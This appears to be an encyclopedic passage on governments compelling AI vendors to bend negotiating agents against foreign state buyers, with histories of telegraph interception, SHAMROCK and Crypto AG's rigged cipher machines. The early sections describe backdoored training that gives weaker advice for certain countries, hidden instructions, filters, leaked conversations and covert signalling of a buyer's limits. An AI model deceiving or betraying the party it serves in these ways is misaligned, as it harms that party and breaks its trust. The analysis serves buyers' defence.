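# State compulsion of AI providers to tilt delegates in interstate bargaining

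## How a government could bend a negotiating agent it does not own

In state compulsion of AI providers, a government uses its legal power over an AI company to change what the company's products do for their customers. Governments have pressured telegraph and cipher companies in a similar way for about a century. The practice becomes a problem for diplomacy when the customer is a foreign state that uses the product to help it bargain.

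A *delegate* is an AI agent that negotiates for a party or advises its negotiators. The *buyer* is the state or other party whose interests the delegate should serve. The *vendor* is the company that makes or runs the delegate, and the *vendor's state* is the government with legal power over that company. If Kenya's trade ministry uses a Californian company's model to prepare for talks, the ministry is the buyer, the company is the vendor and the United States is the vendor's state. The vendor's state may be the other party in those talks, an ally of that party, or a government that would prefer the talks to fail.

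If one company builds a negotiation tool on another company's model, a delegation that relies on the tool depends on both companies. If the companies are based in different countries, the delegation also depends on two governments.

### How governments use AI in negotiation in 2026

Companies are ahead of states in using AI to negotiate. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, reports that business agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, and that firms are still working out how much authority to give them. Public accounts of diplomacy describe AI being used mostly for preparation.

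The clearest statement from a working negotiator comes from Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation. According to the news agency ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), he said in November that one can load data into a model, ask what a diplomatic agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the result, and he praised Russian models for the purpose. But АПН, in *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), found it unclear whether he meant a Russian model, since he had shortly before described talking about Russia with Grok, an American one. This evidence is thin, and talking with Grok is very different from drafting a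 treaty with it, but it matters a good deal which country's model processes the draft.

The US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI and spread its internal chatbot, StateChat, across the department, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. In *Leading from the Edge*, published in The Foreign Service Journal, Kruchoski (2026) describes a six-hour event at which ten teams of diplomats built tools that included chatbots for negotiation training. One officer used three AI systems to study reactions to a speech, review cable traffic and draft recommendations, and finished several days' work in an afternoon. Kruchoski adds that such tools are not for high-stakes use, and argues that the real security risk is diplomats working on personal devices and consumer accounts because the official tools fall short. A foreign ministry can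 therefore come to rely on a foreign AI delegate without ever having decided to buy one.

More ambitious systems are planned or in development. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) urged the State Department to build a secure, department-wide system that includes negotiation modelling. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* describes a simulator of a Ukraine–Russia peace agreement that draws on 374 earlier agreements and aims to support Western diplomats. In February 2026 Belfer researchers presented plans for research agents, dashboards that track each party's position, and live transcription. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) records that the panellists agreed people must keep the authority to decide. An audience member asked about data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and prompt injection (slipping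 commands into the text it reads). Both are ways for an outsider to tamper with a system, and a government with authority over the vendor may need neither.

Small states would probably be the first to buy a foreign delegate. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* estimates that three diplomats with well-configured agents could do work that used to require fifteen. The delegations that would gain the most from this come mostly from countries without a leading AI company. An article in The Foreign Service Journal notes that many countries already accept AI tools from China, India or Estonia.

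None of these accounts describes an AI agent with the power to settle on a state's behalf. But even when a minister makes the final decision, a delegate's bad advice about what the other side will accept can lead the minister to sign a worse deal.

### Leak, skew and withdrawal

A government could *tilt* a delegate, or bend it against its buyer, in three ways. A *leak* passes the buyer's instructions, limits or messages to someone else. A *skew* changes the delegate's advice or offers so that the buyer gets a worse deal. A *withdrawal* is cutting off or weakening the service, or a threat to do either.

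How a government could tilt a delegate depends largely on where the model runs. A trained model consists of a large set of stored numbers, its *weights*, and anyone who has the weights can run it. A *hosted model* runs on the vendor's or a cloud company's computers, and the buyer reaches it over a network. A *locally run model* has its weights on computers that the buyer controls. What follows covers only what is technically possible, not whether a government has ever done these things to a delegate or whether its law would let it demand them.

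The earliest point at which a government could have the agent tilted is during training. The vendor could add examples that teach the model to give slightly weaker advice when the text points to a certain country or dispute, and normal advice otherwise. This bias would be stored in the weights, so it would remain when the buyer runs the model on its own machines. But the vendor has to train it in before delivery, which means guessing which talks will matter and how the buyer will describe them.

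Hidden instructions are much more flexible. Vendors of hosted models commonly place hidden text before the customer's first message to set tone and rules. An added line could tell the delegate to assume that the customer is anxious to settle. The vendor can add the line for a single customer on the morning of the talks and delete it that evening, so a customer who tests the model a week later will find nothing wrong.

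Filters are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs and outputs while it runs. Providers normally use them to block dangerous requests, but the same filters could remove one option from a list of proposals or send a particular buyer's questions to a weaker model without notice.

The simplest way to leak information is to copy the stored conversations, which doesn't require touching the model. These may be more valuable than an intercepted cable because they contain the buyer's questions, the fallback positions it considered and the options it rejected. One contributor to The Foreign Service Journal asks who looks after diplomatic data when AI platforms run on private infrastructure. A vendor's promise to delete conversations quickly stops helping if a government forces the vendor to keep them.

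A government could also work through updates, because a vendor can replace a hosted model without changing its name. A ministry that tested the model carefully in March may be using a different one to bargain in June.

| Point of entry | What it could do | Does it need a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Skew; leak, if the delegate can send messages out | No |
| Hidden instructions | Skew; leak, if the delegate can send messages out | Yes, in general |
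| Filters | Skew; withdrawal, by weakening answers | Yes, in general |
| Stored conversations | Leak | Yes, in general |
| Updates | Any tilt | No, but the buyer of a locally run model can refuse them |

Some buyers will run the weights with the vendor's software, which could carry hidden instructions and filters or send copies of conversations to the vendor. Running the model locally fully protects a buyer against these risks only if the buyer also controls the software around the model and the network connection. Even then, a delegate secretly trained to do so could in principle signal its buyer's negotiating limit through a pattern of offers that the counterpart knew how to read, though this is far-fetched.

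A vendor can withdraw a hosted model in a minute by closing the buyer's account, but it cannot shut off a local copy. The buyer of a local copy would still lose later versions and fixes. The most directly relevant recent case is the US export order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models.

### Owning, ordering, pressing and asking

So far the vendor has done whatever its government wished. Why would it?

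The government may own the agent's provider. The American and West German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, so they did not need to persuade anyone outside the arrangement. A buyer in that position is unknowingly dealing with a foreign intelligence service.

The government may also use *compulsion*, a legal order that the vendor must obey or face a penalty. What it can compel depends on the wording of the law. A duty to hand over records might easily cover stored conversations, while an order to make a product give bad advice needs its own legal basis. A secrecy rule may stop the vendor from warning the buyer. However, an order leaves a written record, and in some countries the vendor can fight it in court.

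*Leverage* is pressure without a direct order, such as a threat to withhold an export licence or a government contract. It suits a government whose legal powers are weak or slow. The vendor has no order to appeal, and it can later describe its compliance as a business decision.

The last possibility is that the government asks and the vendor helps willingly, out of patriotism or in hope of later favours. In that case, legal limits on what a government may *order* do little to protect the buyer. A ministry that hires lawyers to read the surveillance statutes of the vendor's state will learn about compulsion, but may learn almost nothing about the other three routes.

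(A government can also break into a vendor's systems without the vendor's knowledge. But any capable intelligence service can try that, against a vendor in any country, so its legal power over the vendor adds little.)

### What a tilt costs the buyer

Suppose two states divide 100 units of something both want. A party's *walk-away value* is what it gets if they make no deal, and so the least it should accept. The buyer's is 40 and the other side's is 20. Together they could have 60 without agreeing, so agreement creates a surplus of 40. If they split the surplus evenly, each adds 20 to its walk-away value, and the buyer gets 60 and the other side 40. In general, under this rule:

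buyer's share = 50 + (buyer's walk-away value − other side's walk-away value) / 2

If a skewed delegate treats the buyer's 40 as 20, the two sides look equally placed, the surplus appears to be 60, and an even split gives each side 50. The buyer loses 10 units to the other side. It sees an offer of 50, against 40 for walking away, so it accepts, which is the right choice given what it knows.

Each unit by which the delegate understates the buyer's fallback reduces the buyer's payoff by half a unit. If the delegate treated the 40 as zero, the buyer would still get 40, and only then would it be indifferent between signing and refusing. The buyer's power to refuse therefore does not protect it from any loss smaller than 20 units, its whole gain from the deal.

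A careful buyer might notice if its delegate used the wrong figure for the buyer's own walk-away value. An error in the other side's value is harder to notice, because the buyer never knew the true figure. If the delegate keeps the buyer's 40 but overstates the other side's 20 as 40, the formula again gives 50. The delegate's warning would sound sensible: the other side has good alternatives, and pushing beyond 50 risks the whole agreement.

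The even split is a convenient assumption, and actual bargains also depend on patience, skill and domestic politics. But the direction of the result should hold wherever a party with better alternatives tends to get a better deal.

Leaking the buyer's walk-away value of 40 does damage in a different way. The leak changes nothing if both walk-away values are already public and both sides have settled on an even split. But suppose the other side can make one final take-it-or-leave-it offer and thinks the buyer's walk-away value is equally likely to be 40 or 55. If it offers 41, it has a half chance of keeping 59 and a half chance that the talks collapse and leave it with 20, for an average of 39.5. If it offers 56, the buyer accepts in either case and the other side keeps 44. The other side does better by offering 56, so the buyer gets 56.

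Once the other side learns that the true figure is 40, it offers 41 and keeps 59. The buyer still accepts, since 41 beats 40. Because of the leak, the buyer gets 15 units less than it would otherwise have been offered, and 19 less than under the even split. The delegate's advice may have been excellent throughout, and no test of that advice would reveal a problem.

When the vendor's state threatens to withdraw the delegate, the buyer at least knows it is being threatened. If losing the delegate halfway through the talks would set the buyer back 8 units through delay and mistakes, the state can demand a concession worth up to 8 for leaving the service on. The buyer could lower that figure by keeping a second delegate in reserve.

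### Bargains over shared futures

A buyer that uses an agent for many deals has some chance of detecting that it is skewed. A ministry that negotiates forty fishing quotas, for example, could compare its results with those of similar countries and begin to suspect a problem. With a one-time deal it has no series of results to compare, and the deals with the most at stake may be one-time deals.

The idea behind them comes from *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), a philosophy paper about trade that becomes possible because the parties hold different moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two gifts would largely cancel out, and both think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 there. Neither has changed their mind about guns, but both think the deal makes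 the world better off.

Ord's analysis has the same structure as the division of 100 units. He scores each possible arrangement on each party's moral view. The default is what happens if the parties do not trade, and a party will refuse any arrangement it scores below that. He calls the gain over the default the "moral surplus". He leaves the choice among acceptable arrangements to bargaining theory, but warns that the parties may lose a considerable part of the surplus depending on how they negotiate.

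A *bargain over shared futures* applies this on the largest scale. It is an agreement among states or groups with different values on how to use long-run resources, including those beyond Earth. For example, one bloc might want Earth and the nearby planets left much as they are, while another cares mainly about how many good lives there will be over the very long run. The second bloc can do most of what it wants with resources far away, so each could get nearly everything it cares about if they can agree on terms and keep to them. States do not bargain over distant stars today, though they have treaties on Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space.

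In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how humanity might reach a future close to the best it could have. They doubt that everyone will come to agree on the right values. They think the most likely route is partial agreement on values, together with trade or compromise among those who still differ. If they are right, much depends on how well such bargaining goes.

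A tilt would have more room in a bargain over space resources than in one over a fishing quota, partly because the default, what each party would do without an agreement, is harder to know. Ord points out that a party to a moral trade needs to trust that the other would not have done the same thing anyway, and that people may not know even what they themselves would have done. He expects this difficulty to be smallest over periods such as a year and to grow with time. A state asked what it would do with space resources over several centuries without an agreement has no settled figure to check its delegate against, and would probably ask the delegate.

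A government could also skew which options a delegate presents. Ord describes two people who could achieve more by joining forces on one project, but each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project, so no deal is acceptable to both. They could create one by tossing a coin to decide whose project to join, or by paying the person who gives way. A skewed delegate could leave the buyer believing that no agreement was possible just by never mentioning the coin toss, without having to argue for bad terms.

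The buyer would also struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary flaw. Digital Watch reports that Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, warned on the Belfer panel that models without broad multilingual training may favour individual welfare over communal outlooks such as the African philosophy of Ubuntu. A delegate with that slant would misstate some buyers' values even if no government had interfered, and a deliberate skew in the same direction would look much the same from outside.

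Leaks could also make extortion easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that threats and extortion could cancel or even reverse the gains from trade. To threaten a party effectively, an extortionist has to know what that party most wants to prevent. A buyer that wants good advice on a bargain about values has to give its delegate this information, so a leak could reveal it to an extortionist along with the buyer's walk-away value.

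## American telegraph companies and foreign diplomats' messages, 1919 to 1975

Before computers, a government bargaining abroad usually had to send its instructions through a telegraph company, often a foreign one. The company gave no advice, but it handled every message, so its own government could use it to obtain them. For much of the twentieth century, American officials obtained foreign diplomats' messages this way, mostly by asking the companies for copies.

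### How the Cipher Bureau got its telegrams

During the First World War, censorship laws gave the US government access to every message that commercial telegraph and cable companies carried. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran the Army section that tried to read the coded ones. The State and War Departments agreed in May 1919 to keep his section going in peacetime, according to the National Security Agency's biography *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. The section became known as the Cipher Bureau. It moved to New York, where several cable companies with international connections had offices, and used a firm that sold code books to businesses as cover.

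Wartime censorship ended with the peace, but Western Union and Postal Telegraph kept supplying telegrams under what the NSA biography calls an "arrangement" with the State or War Department. Little evidence shows how officials persuaded them. In the magazine *Liberty* in October 1931, Yardley recalled relying on an informant in Washington who sent him copies. He complained that because the government did not control the American cable lines, he sometimes struggled to get telegrams and had to turn to "dangerous espionage". The companies seem to have grown more reluctant during the 1920s.

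It is also unclear which law they were breaking. Markle's history thesis, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (1985), cites an Army officer who admitted after the bureau closed that its work had technically violated the law. The ban that later worried the companies' lawyers dates only from 1934.

Britain compelled American telegraph companies to hand over messages. Clarence Mackay, president of Postal Telegraph, told a US Senate committee in the winter of 1920–21 that his company had to give the British government all messages ten days after sending or receiving them. Britain claimed this right under the licences companies needed to land cables there. Western Union's president assured the senators that the Admiralty only stored the bags of telegrams overnight and that nobody read them. Yardley didn't believe him, since photographing a telegram takes seconds. Britain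 had legal power over these American companies because they did business on its territory, so a customer who checked only a company's nationality would have missed the risk.

American politicians could compel companies too, although Yardley's Cipher Bureau depended on the companies' goodwill for its regular supply of messages. A codebreaker's recollections, published by the NSA, describe how Congressman Hamilton Fish requisitioned a truckload or two of coded messages between Moscow and its trading agency from New York telegraph offices. This happened in the early days of the Army unit that replaced the Cipher Bureau.

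### The Washington Naval Conference

The bureau's best-known work was at the Washington Naval Conference, which ran from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States, Britain and Japan were building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at great expense. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference by proposing that they stop building these ships for ten years, scrap dozens of them and fix their fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. The US Navy's General Board had wanted a fleet twice as strong as Japan's.

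Japan's delegation, led by Admiral Baron Kato, asked for a 10:7 ratio of American to Japanese tonnage. Under the limits in the final treaty, a ratio of 10:7 instead of 10:6 would have allowed Japan another 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size permitted.

Yardley's staff of fourteen read the delegation's cables throughout the talks. Markle follows the cables in order. On 16 November the delegation told Tokyo that it would seek 10:7. The figure came from the delegates rather than their government, so Hughes had some reason to think Tokyo might not insist on it. Three days later Tokyo replied with bargaining positions ranging from 10:7.5 to 10:7.

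On 28 November Tokyo sent message number 700, which Yardley's staff decoded on 2 December. The NSA quotes its instruction to Kato to "avoid any clash with Great Britain and America, especially America", over arms limitation. According to Markle's summary of the rest, Kato was to take a moderate attitude and work for 10:7, and could fall back to 10:6.5 if he failed. After that he could accept 10:6, but only if Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship and the powers reduced their Pacific fortifications or froze them as they stood. He was to avoid Hughes's original plan, which was 10:6 without those conditions, if he possibly could. The NSA biography accurately describes the cable as permission to accept 5:5:3 (the same ratio as 10:6) if pressed, but omits the conditions.

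Around 10 December the Japanese government gave up on a 10:7 ratio. On 15 December the three powers announced a freeze on fortifications to go with the 10:6 ratio. The freeze covered the American possessions of Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the other two powers adjusted their fleets to compensate. With France and Italy included, the final ratio was 5:5:3:1.75:1.75.

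### How much the decrypts changed

Yardley compared the conference to a game of stud poker in which he had seen "your opponent's hole card". According to the NSA biography, too, Hughes only had to keep pressing. Nedved (2023) also credits the bureau with learning that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were asking, and with a similar success over Yap, a Pacific island where undersea cables met. Ladislas Farago's popular history *The Broken Seal* (1967) implied that Hughes's success depended essentially on the decrypts. Markle argues that Farago gave codebreaking too much credit, and that the decrypts mostly confirmed a position Hughes had taken before the conference and hardly changed during it.

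The dates support Markle on the ratio. On 27 November, five days before Yardley's staff decoded message 700, Hughes told Charles Warren, his ambassador in Tokyo, that he would stand by his original proposal. Earlier decrypts may have helped him decide that, but he was learning much the same things openly. Kato told reporters on 17 November that Japan wanted "slightly greater than 60 percent", and Hughes quoted the figure from the newspapers in a telegram that month, published by the Office of the Historian as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. Warren reported on 23 November that the Japanese government strongly desired an agreement. In early December he added, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, that the foreign minister was ready to yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific agreement that included fortifications.

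On 1 December Kato himself told Lord Balfour, who led the British delegation, that an understanding on Pacific defences would help him explain a 10:6 ratio to the Japanese public. He agreed that Balfour could tell Hughes, and the three men met on 2 December, the day Yardley's staff decoded the cable.

Japan also had poor alternatives to a deal, whether or not anyone leaked that fact. It was spending as much as a third of its national budget on naval construction. Kato warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, an arms race would leave Japan with less than the 60 per cent it was resisting.

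Hughes gave up little by making the American concession on fortifications, because Senate leaders had already told the delegation that Congress would not fund the navy's plans. The concession mattered a great deal to Japan. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), which is critical of the treaties, calls the quarrel over a naval ratio of 6 or 7 to 10 "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective, and says that Japan achieved it.

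The decrypts probably made Hughes more confident about the ratio without changing it, and helped him more in the details. On 2 December Kato told him that the demand for 10:7 had originated in Tokyo and had the government's support, and Hughes had good reason to doubt both claims. In January the powers argued over which Japanese islands the freeze should cover. Hughes could read Kato's advice to Tokyo that there was "nothing to do but accept it", and later messages in which Kato made the American and British case to his own government. Japan gave way on the Bonin Islands, Amami-Oshima and finally Okinawa, while Hughes agreed to include the Aleutians. Japan may well have lost something here because of the leak, since Hughes was adding demands while he could watch its resistance weaken.

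The Japanese public learned of the leak in 1931, when Yardley, out of work after the State Department withdrew the bureau's funding in 1929, published a book about it. Japanese newspapers ran headlines such as "Treachery at the Washington Conference". Critics attacked Baron Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington during the talks and was now foreign minister, for failing to change the codes. The ratio was already unpopular with Japan's admirals, and the discovery gave opponents of the agreement a new grievance against Shidehara, who had helped to negotiate it.

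### The San Francisco conference of 1945

Delegations from fifty countries met in San Francisco between April and June 1945 to write the United Nations Charter, while the war with Japan was still going on. The Church Committee, which investigated the US intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, explains in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* that wartime censorship laws made all international messages available to military censors. The censors gave military intelligence copies of the foreign traffic it wanted. A delegation that cabled home from San Francisco was therefore using a company that had to let the host government see its messages.

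By then, American codebreakers had solved French and Latin American codes. *Cryptanalysis for Peacetime* (Schlesinger, 1995) links codebreaking to the birth and structure of the United Nations, and the usual claim is that it helped Washington shape the organisation to its liking. The size of that effect is hard to judge, because the United States was the host and the strongest power at the conference and would have got much of what it wanted without reading anyone's cables.

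### SHAMROCK

The censors' access was due to end with the war, and the Army wanted to keep it. On 18 August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the three main international telegraph companies for foreign governments' messages. But Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 generally prohibited anyone who handled a message by wire or radio from disclosing its contents or existence.

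An ITT official "very definitely and finally refused" to take part. Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the programme illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that it would not want to be "the only non-cooperative company on this project". ITT's president agreed the same day, provided the attorney general did not find the programme illegal, and RCA's president was willing on similar terms. All the companies' lawyers advised against taking part, but the executives were ready to ignore that advice if the attorney general would protect the companies from the consequences.

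The Church Committee found no document showing that he promised to, but all three companies were taking part by early October. They remained nervous, and in December 1947 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, assured ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office asked Congress to relax section 605 so that agencies chosen by the president could obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The amendment apparently went no further, and the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, continued without it. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and the Church Committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked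 for them again.

The government did not compel the companies, and the hint to ITT is the closest thing to leverage in the committee's account. The companies and the NSA both denied that any payment or favour changed hands, and the companies said they helped out of patriotism. On paper, an American statute protected embassies' telegrams in 1945.

Because no formal order existed, there was also very little to review. The Church Committee heard at a public hearing in 1975 that the companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents. By then none of the companies could find an agreement, and the managers who ran the arrangement had assumed it was valid when it was made.

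RCA and ITT gave the NSA's SHAMROCK program nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied a narrower selection. No company official could remember asking what the NSA did with the telegrams. The program's scope grew after RCA moved to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, because the NSA could then sort RCA's messages electronically and pick out telegrams of American citizens on government watch lists. In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

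A company could end the copying, however, as Western Union did when its officials discovered in 1972 that the NSA was still copying messages to one foreign country. The secretary of defense closed the whole programme on 15 May 1975 because, according to the NSA, it no longer produced valuable intelligence and had become more likely to be exposed.

Neither Markle nor the Church Committee describes a company altering a diplomat's telegram. A company could have delayed or garbled one, but it could hardly have forged new instructions from Tokyo to Kato without Japan's codes, and it gave diplomats no advice that it could skew. Copies were useful only if codebreakers could read them, so a strong enough cipher would have protected a delegation even if a company copied every telegram. That is one reason to tamper with cipher machines, as American intelligence later did with the Crypto AG machines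 that Egypt used during the 1978 Camp David talks.

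## Crypto AG and Dual_EC: cipher products designed to be read

After the Second World War, many governments bought their cipher machines from a few specialist manufacturers. The most successful was Crypto AG, based near Zug, Switzerland. For more than half a century, American intelligence influenced which of the company's customers got machines whose messages Americans could read.

Most of the evidence comes from two secret histories. CIA historians finished a 96-page account in 2004, and officials of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, compiled an oral history in 2008. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on both in February 2020. In *The intelligence coup of the century*, Miller (2020) cautions that the histories carry the biases of people describing their own operation, though neither American nor German officials disputed that the documents were genuine.

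### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, was a Russian-born Swedish engineer who fled to the United States in 1940. The US Army ordered about 140,000 of his M-209, a hand-cranked field cipher machine, and he went home rich and fond of Americans. In the early 1950s he built a better machine, the CX-52, whose wheels moved in an irregular pattern that American codebreakers could not at first solve. William Friedman, the most eminent of those codebreakers and Hagelin's friend since the 1930s, warned his superiors that they would soon be unable to read foreign messages if the rest of the world bought the CX-52.

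According to Miller, Hagelin and Friedman shook hands on a deal over dinner in Washington in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, other countries would get older and weaker models, and the Americans would pay him for the lost sales. Nobody signed anything, which may be why accounts disagree about the date. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, dates the agreement to 1953. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two specialists who advised the journalists, describes American officials turning down Friedman's proposals as late as June 1951, while Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted.

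The United States had little legal power over Hagelin, a Swede with a Swiss company, so it relied on friendship, money and its ability to ruin his market by selling off its large stocks of surplus M-209s. He did not always keep his side of the bargain. In 1957, with unsold CX-52s piling up, he secretly sold 347 to countries on the forbidden list. The CIA put the arrangement in writing in 1960 and paid him properly for it. Miller gives the price as $855,000 plus a retainer of $70,000 a year, while Crypto Museum gives it as $600,000 plus $75,000 a year.

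By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80 and wanted to sell Crypto AG. French intelligence offered to buy it jointly with the Germans, and Hagelin told the CIA. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought it together and shut the French out. They paid $5.75 million by Miller's account, or about $7 million by Crypto Museum's. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and need no name in a register. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved. The German company Siemens advised Crypto on technical matters and was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked too many questions.

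### Weakening the machines

A cipher machine of this kind produces a keystream, a long series of characters that looks random, and combines it with the message one character at a time. The receiving machine has the same settings, so it produces the same keystream and can remove it. An eavesdropper who cannot predict the keystream sees only noise. But if the keystream repeats, two stretches of the encrypted text contain the same added characters. Subtracting one stretch from the other cancels the keystream and leaves two pieces of ordinary language mixed together, which codebreakers can separate.

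For the first decade or so, the Americans did not alter the machines and only influenced which customers got which model. Friedman thought Hagelin would refuse to rig them. In the 1960s the CIA and the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would be told different things about how to use a machine safely. A government could then own a sound machine and use it insecurely by following the maker's instructions.

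Electronics gave the NSA a better opportunity, because Hagelin's company needed outside help to design circuits. The new machines used shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, the bits move along one place, the last bit becomes part of the keystream, and the machine fills the empty cell by adding together the bits from certain chosen cells. With a good choice of cells, a four-cell register runs through 15 patterns before repeating, but a bad choice can cut that to seven or fewer. Real machines combined much longer registers, so a customer could not detect a bad choice by briefly inspecting the output.

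Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever mathematician could design such a circuit so that its output looked endlessly random but could still be broken. He tried the idea first on the mechanical CX-52. A careless user could set that machine so that its stream repeated quickly. Jenks made the cycle longer but the wheels' motion predictable to anyone who knew how, and the company advertised the result as a more secure model. Customers ordered it in quantity. The NSA then designed the inner workings of the H-460, Crypto's first electronic machine. It sold badly at first because the machines did not work properly, and the Italian army returned all 82 it received.

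After 1970 the owners could put weak designs into the whole product line. NSA designs reached Crypto's engineers through a front company and Motorola, and German ones came through Siemens. Under the BND's rules for a rigged algorithm, which Miller quotes, the weakness had to escape the usual statistical tests, and the company had to be able to pass it off as a mistake if anyone found it. The machines' ciphers were weaker than they looked, which could cut a codebreaking job from months to seconds. Some later press reports claimed that the machines secretly transmitted their keys, but very few did.

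The NSA still had to intercept the messages. But according to Crypto Museum, by 1977 the agency was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it collected, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29 per cent or less.

### Who got the secure versions

Crypto made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and readable ones for the rest. At first, every NATO country, Sweden and Switzerland could buy the secure version. Sweden and Switzerland were included partly because Hagelin had insisted on it, and a mathematician whom the owners badly needed later made the same demand for Sweden.

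The NSA removed Greece, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Turkey and eventually Belgium, all NATO members, from the list of friends. The Germans objected to selling readable machines to allies, and a former BND director complained that the Americans wanted to treat allies just like countries of the Third World. A country's alliance with the United States therefore gave it no lasting assurance that its machines were secure, and it had no way of learning that its status had changed.

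More than 120 countries bought Crypto equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, by Miller's count, though the documents name only 62 customers. The company had a good reputation, and its location in a neutral country appealed to governments that did not want to depend on either side in the Cold War. It also used unfair methods to win sales. The CIA paid for marketing to keep rival firms from winning contracts, an executive flew to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage, and the owners spread damaging stories about Gretag, a Swiss competitor whose machines they could not read.

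A government that avoided Crypto might still have bought equipment that Western agencies could read. According to Crypto Museum, BND sources described a strategy of visiting every new maker of cipher equipment and offering help with algorithms and export licences in return for readable products. Firms that refused got no such help. The museum lists fourteen companies that the leaked documents describe as under Western control at some point. When Chile threatened to buy from the American company Datotek, Crypto's mathematician replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, because he knew that the NSA would block one.

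### Camp David and the hostage talks

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter hosted Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel at Camp David for peace negotiations. Egypt was a Crypto customer, and Miller reports that the NSA monitored Sadat's communications with Cairo during the talks. Swissinfo's *How manipulated Swiss tech shaped world politics* adds that the Americans could follow Egypt's contacts with its Arab allies. The CIA's history describes the value of reading Egypt's diplomatic correspondence during the negotiations as "Priceless". The intelligence historian Richard Aldrich compared Carter to a poker player who could see all the cards, much as Yardley had described the Washington Naval Conference.

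In 1976 Egypt's experts, like Italy's, discovered that the H-460's cipher was weak and demanded an explanation. Crypto took the machines back and fitted a better cipher that the NSA could still read with more computing power. In the autumn of 1978, around the time of the Camp David talks, the Egyptians complained about a different machine, the T-450. A Crypto engineer who knew nothing of the operation devised a repair that would have made the machine impenetrable. The NSA won the internal argument over which repair to use, and Egypt received the NSA's version. None of these accounts connects the complaint to the talks or identifies the machine that carried Sadat's messages.

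Carter was a mediator and was not seeking territory from Egypt, but knowing what Sadat told Cairo and how other Arab governments were reacting would have helped him judge which Egyptian demands were firm and which he could press Sadat to drop. That could have left Egypt with worse terms. It could also have saved the talks, since a mediator who knows a party's real limits is less likely to push it into walking out. Egypt regained the Sinai peninsula, its main territorial aim, while the accords left the future of the Palestinians largely to later negotiations. It is unclear whether Sadat could have obtained more for the Palestinians with a secure cipher.

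The leak may have been worse for Egypt than Carter's role suggests. Miller lists Israel among at least four countries that knew of the operation or received intelligence from it. He does not say that Israel received anything about Egypt's position at Camp David, and the Americans had good reasons not to share such material. But a buyer like Egypt would have had no control over whether they did.

For the Washington Naval Conference, historians can compare a decoded telegram with what the American delegation did next, but the published accounts of Camp David do not allow such a comparison. Miller found that the documents discuss the intelligence in broad terms and give little insight into how anyone used it. "Priceless" is an agency's assessment of its own work, and no example of a changed proposal supports it.

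The other well-documented negotiation was over the 52 Americans whom Iran held hostage from November 1979. Algeria, a neutral intermediary, carried messages between Washington and Tehran, and both Iran and Algeria used Crypto machines. Bobby Ray Inman, then director of the NSA, recalled that Carter regularly called to ask how Ayatollah Khomeini's government was reacting to the latest message, and that the agency could answer about 85 per cent of the time. The CIA's historians, as quoted by Swissinfo, counted the reading of Algeria's communications among the most important advantages in the affair. Yet knowing much of what the other side was thinking did not get Carter an early deal. The hostages were held for 444 days, and Iran released them only on the day he left office.

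Switzerland used the same weakness in a dispute of its own. According to Swissinfo, a member of the Swiss parliamentary inquiry told reporters that intercepts from Crypto devices had helped the country, especially in the Libyan hostage affair. Libya had stopped two Swiss businessmen from leaving in 2008, and the Swiss government spent many months bargaining for their return. It is not publicly known what the government learned from the intercepts or whether they helped it settle on better terms.

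### Engineers who noticed

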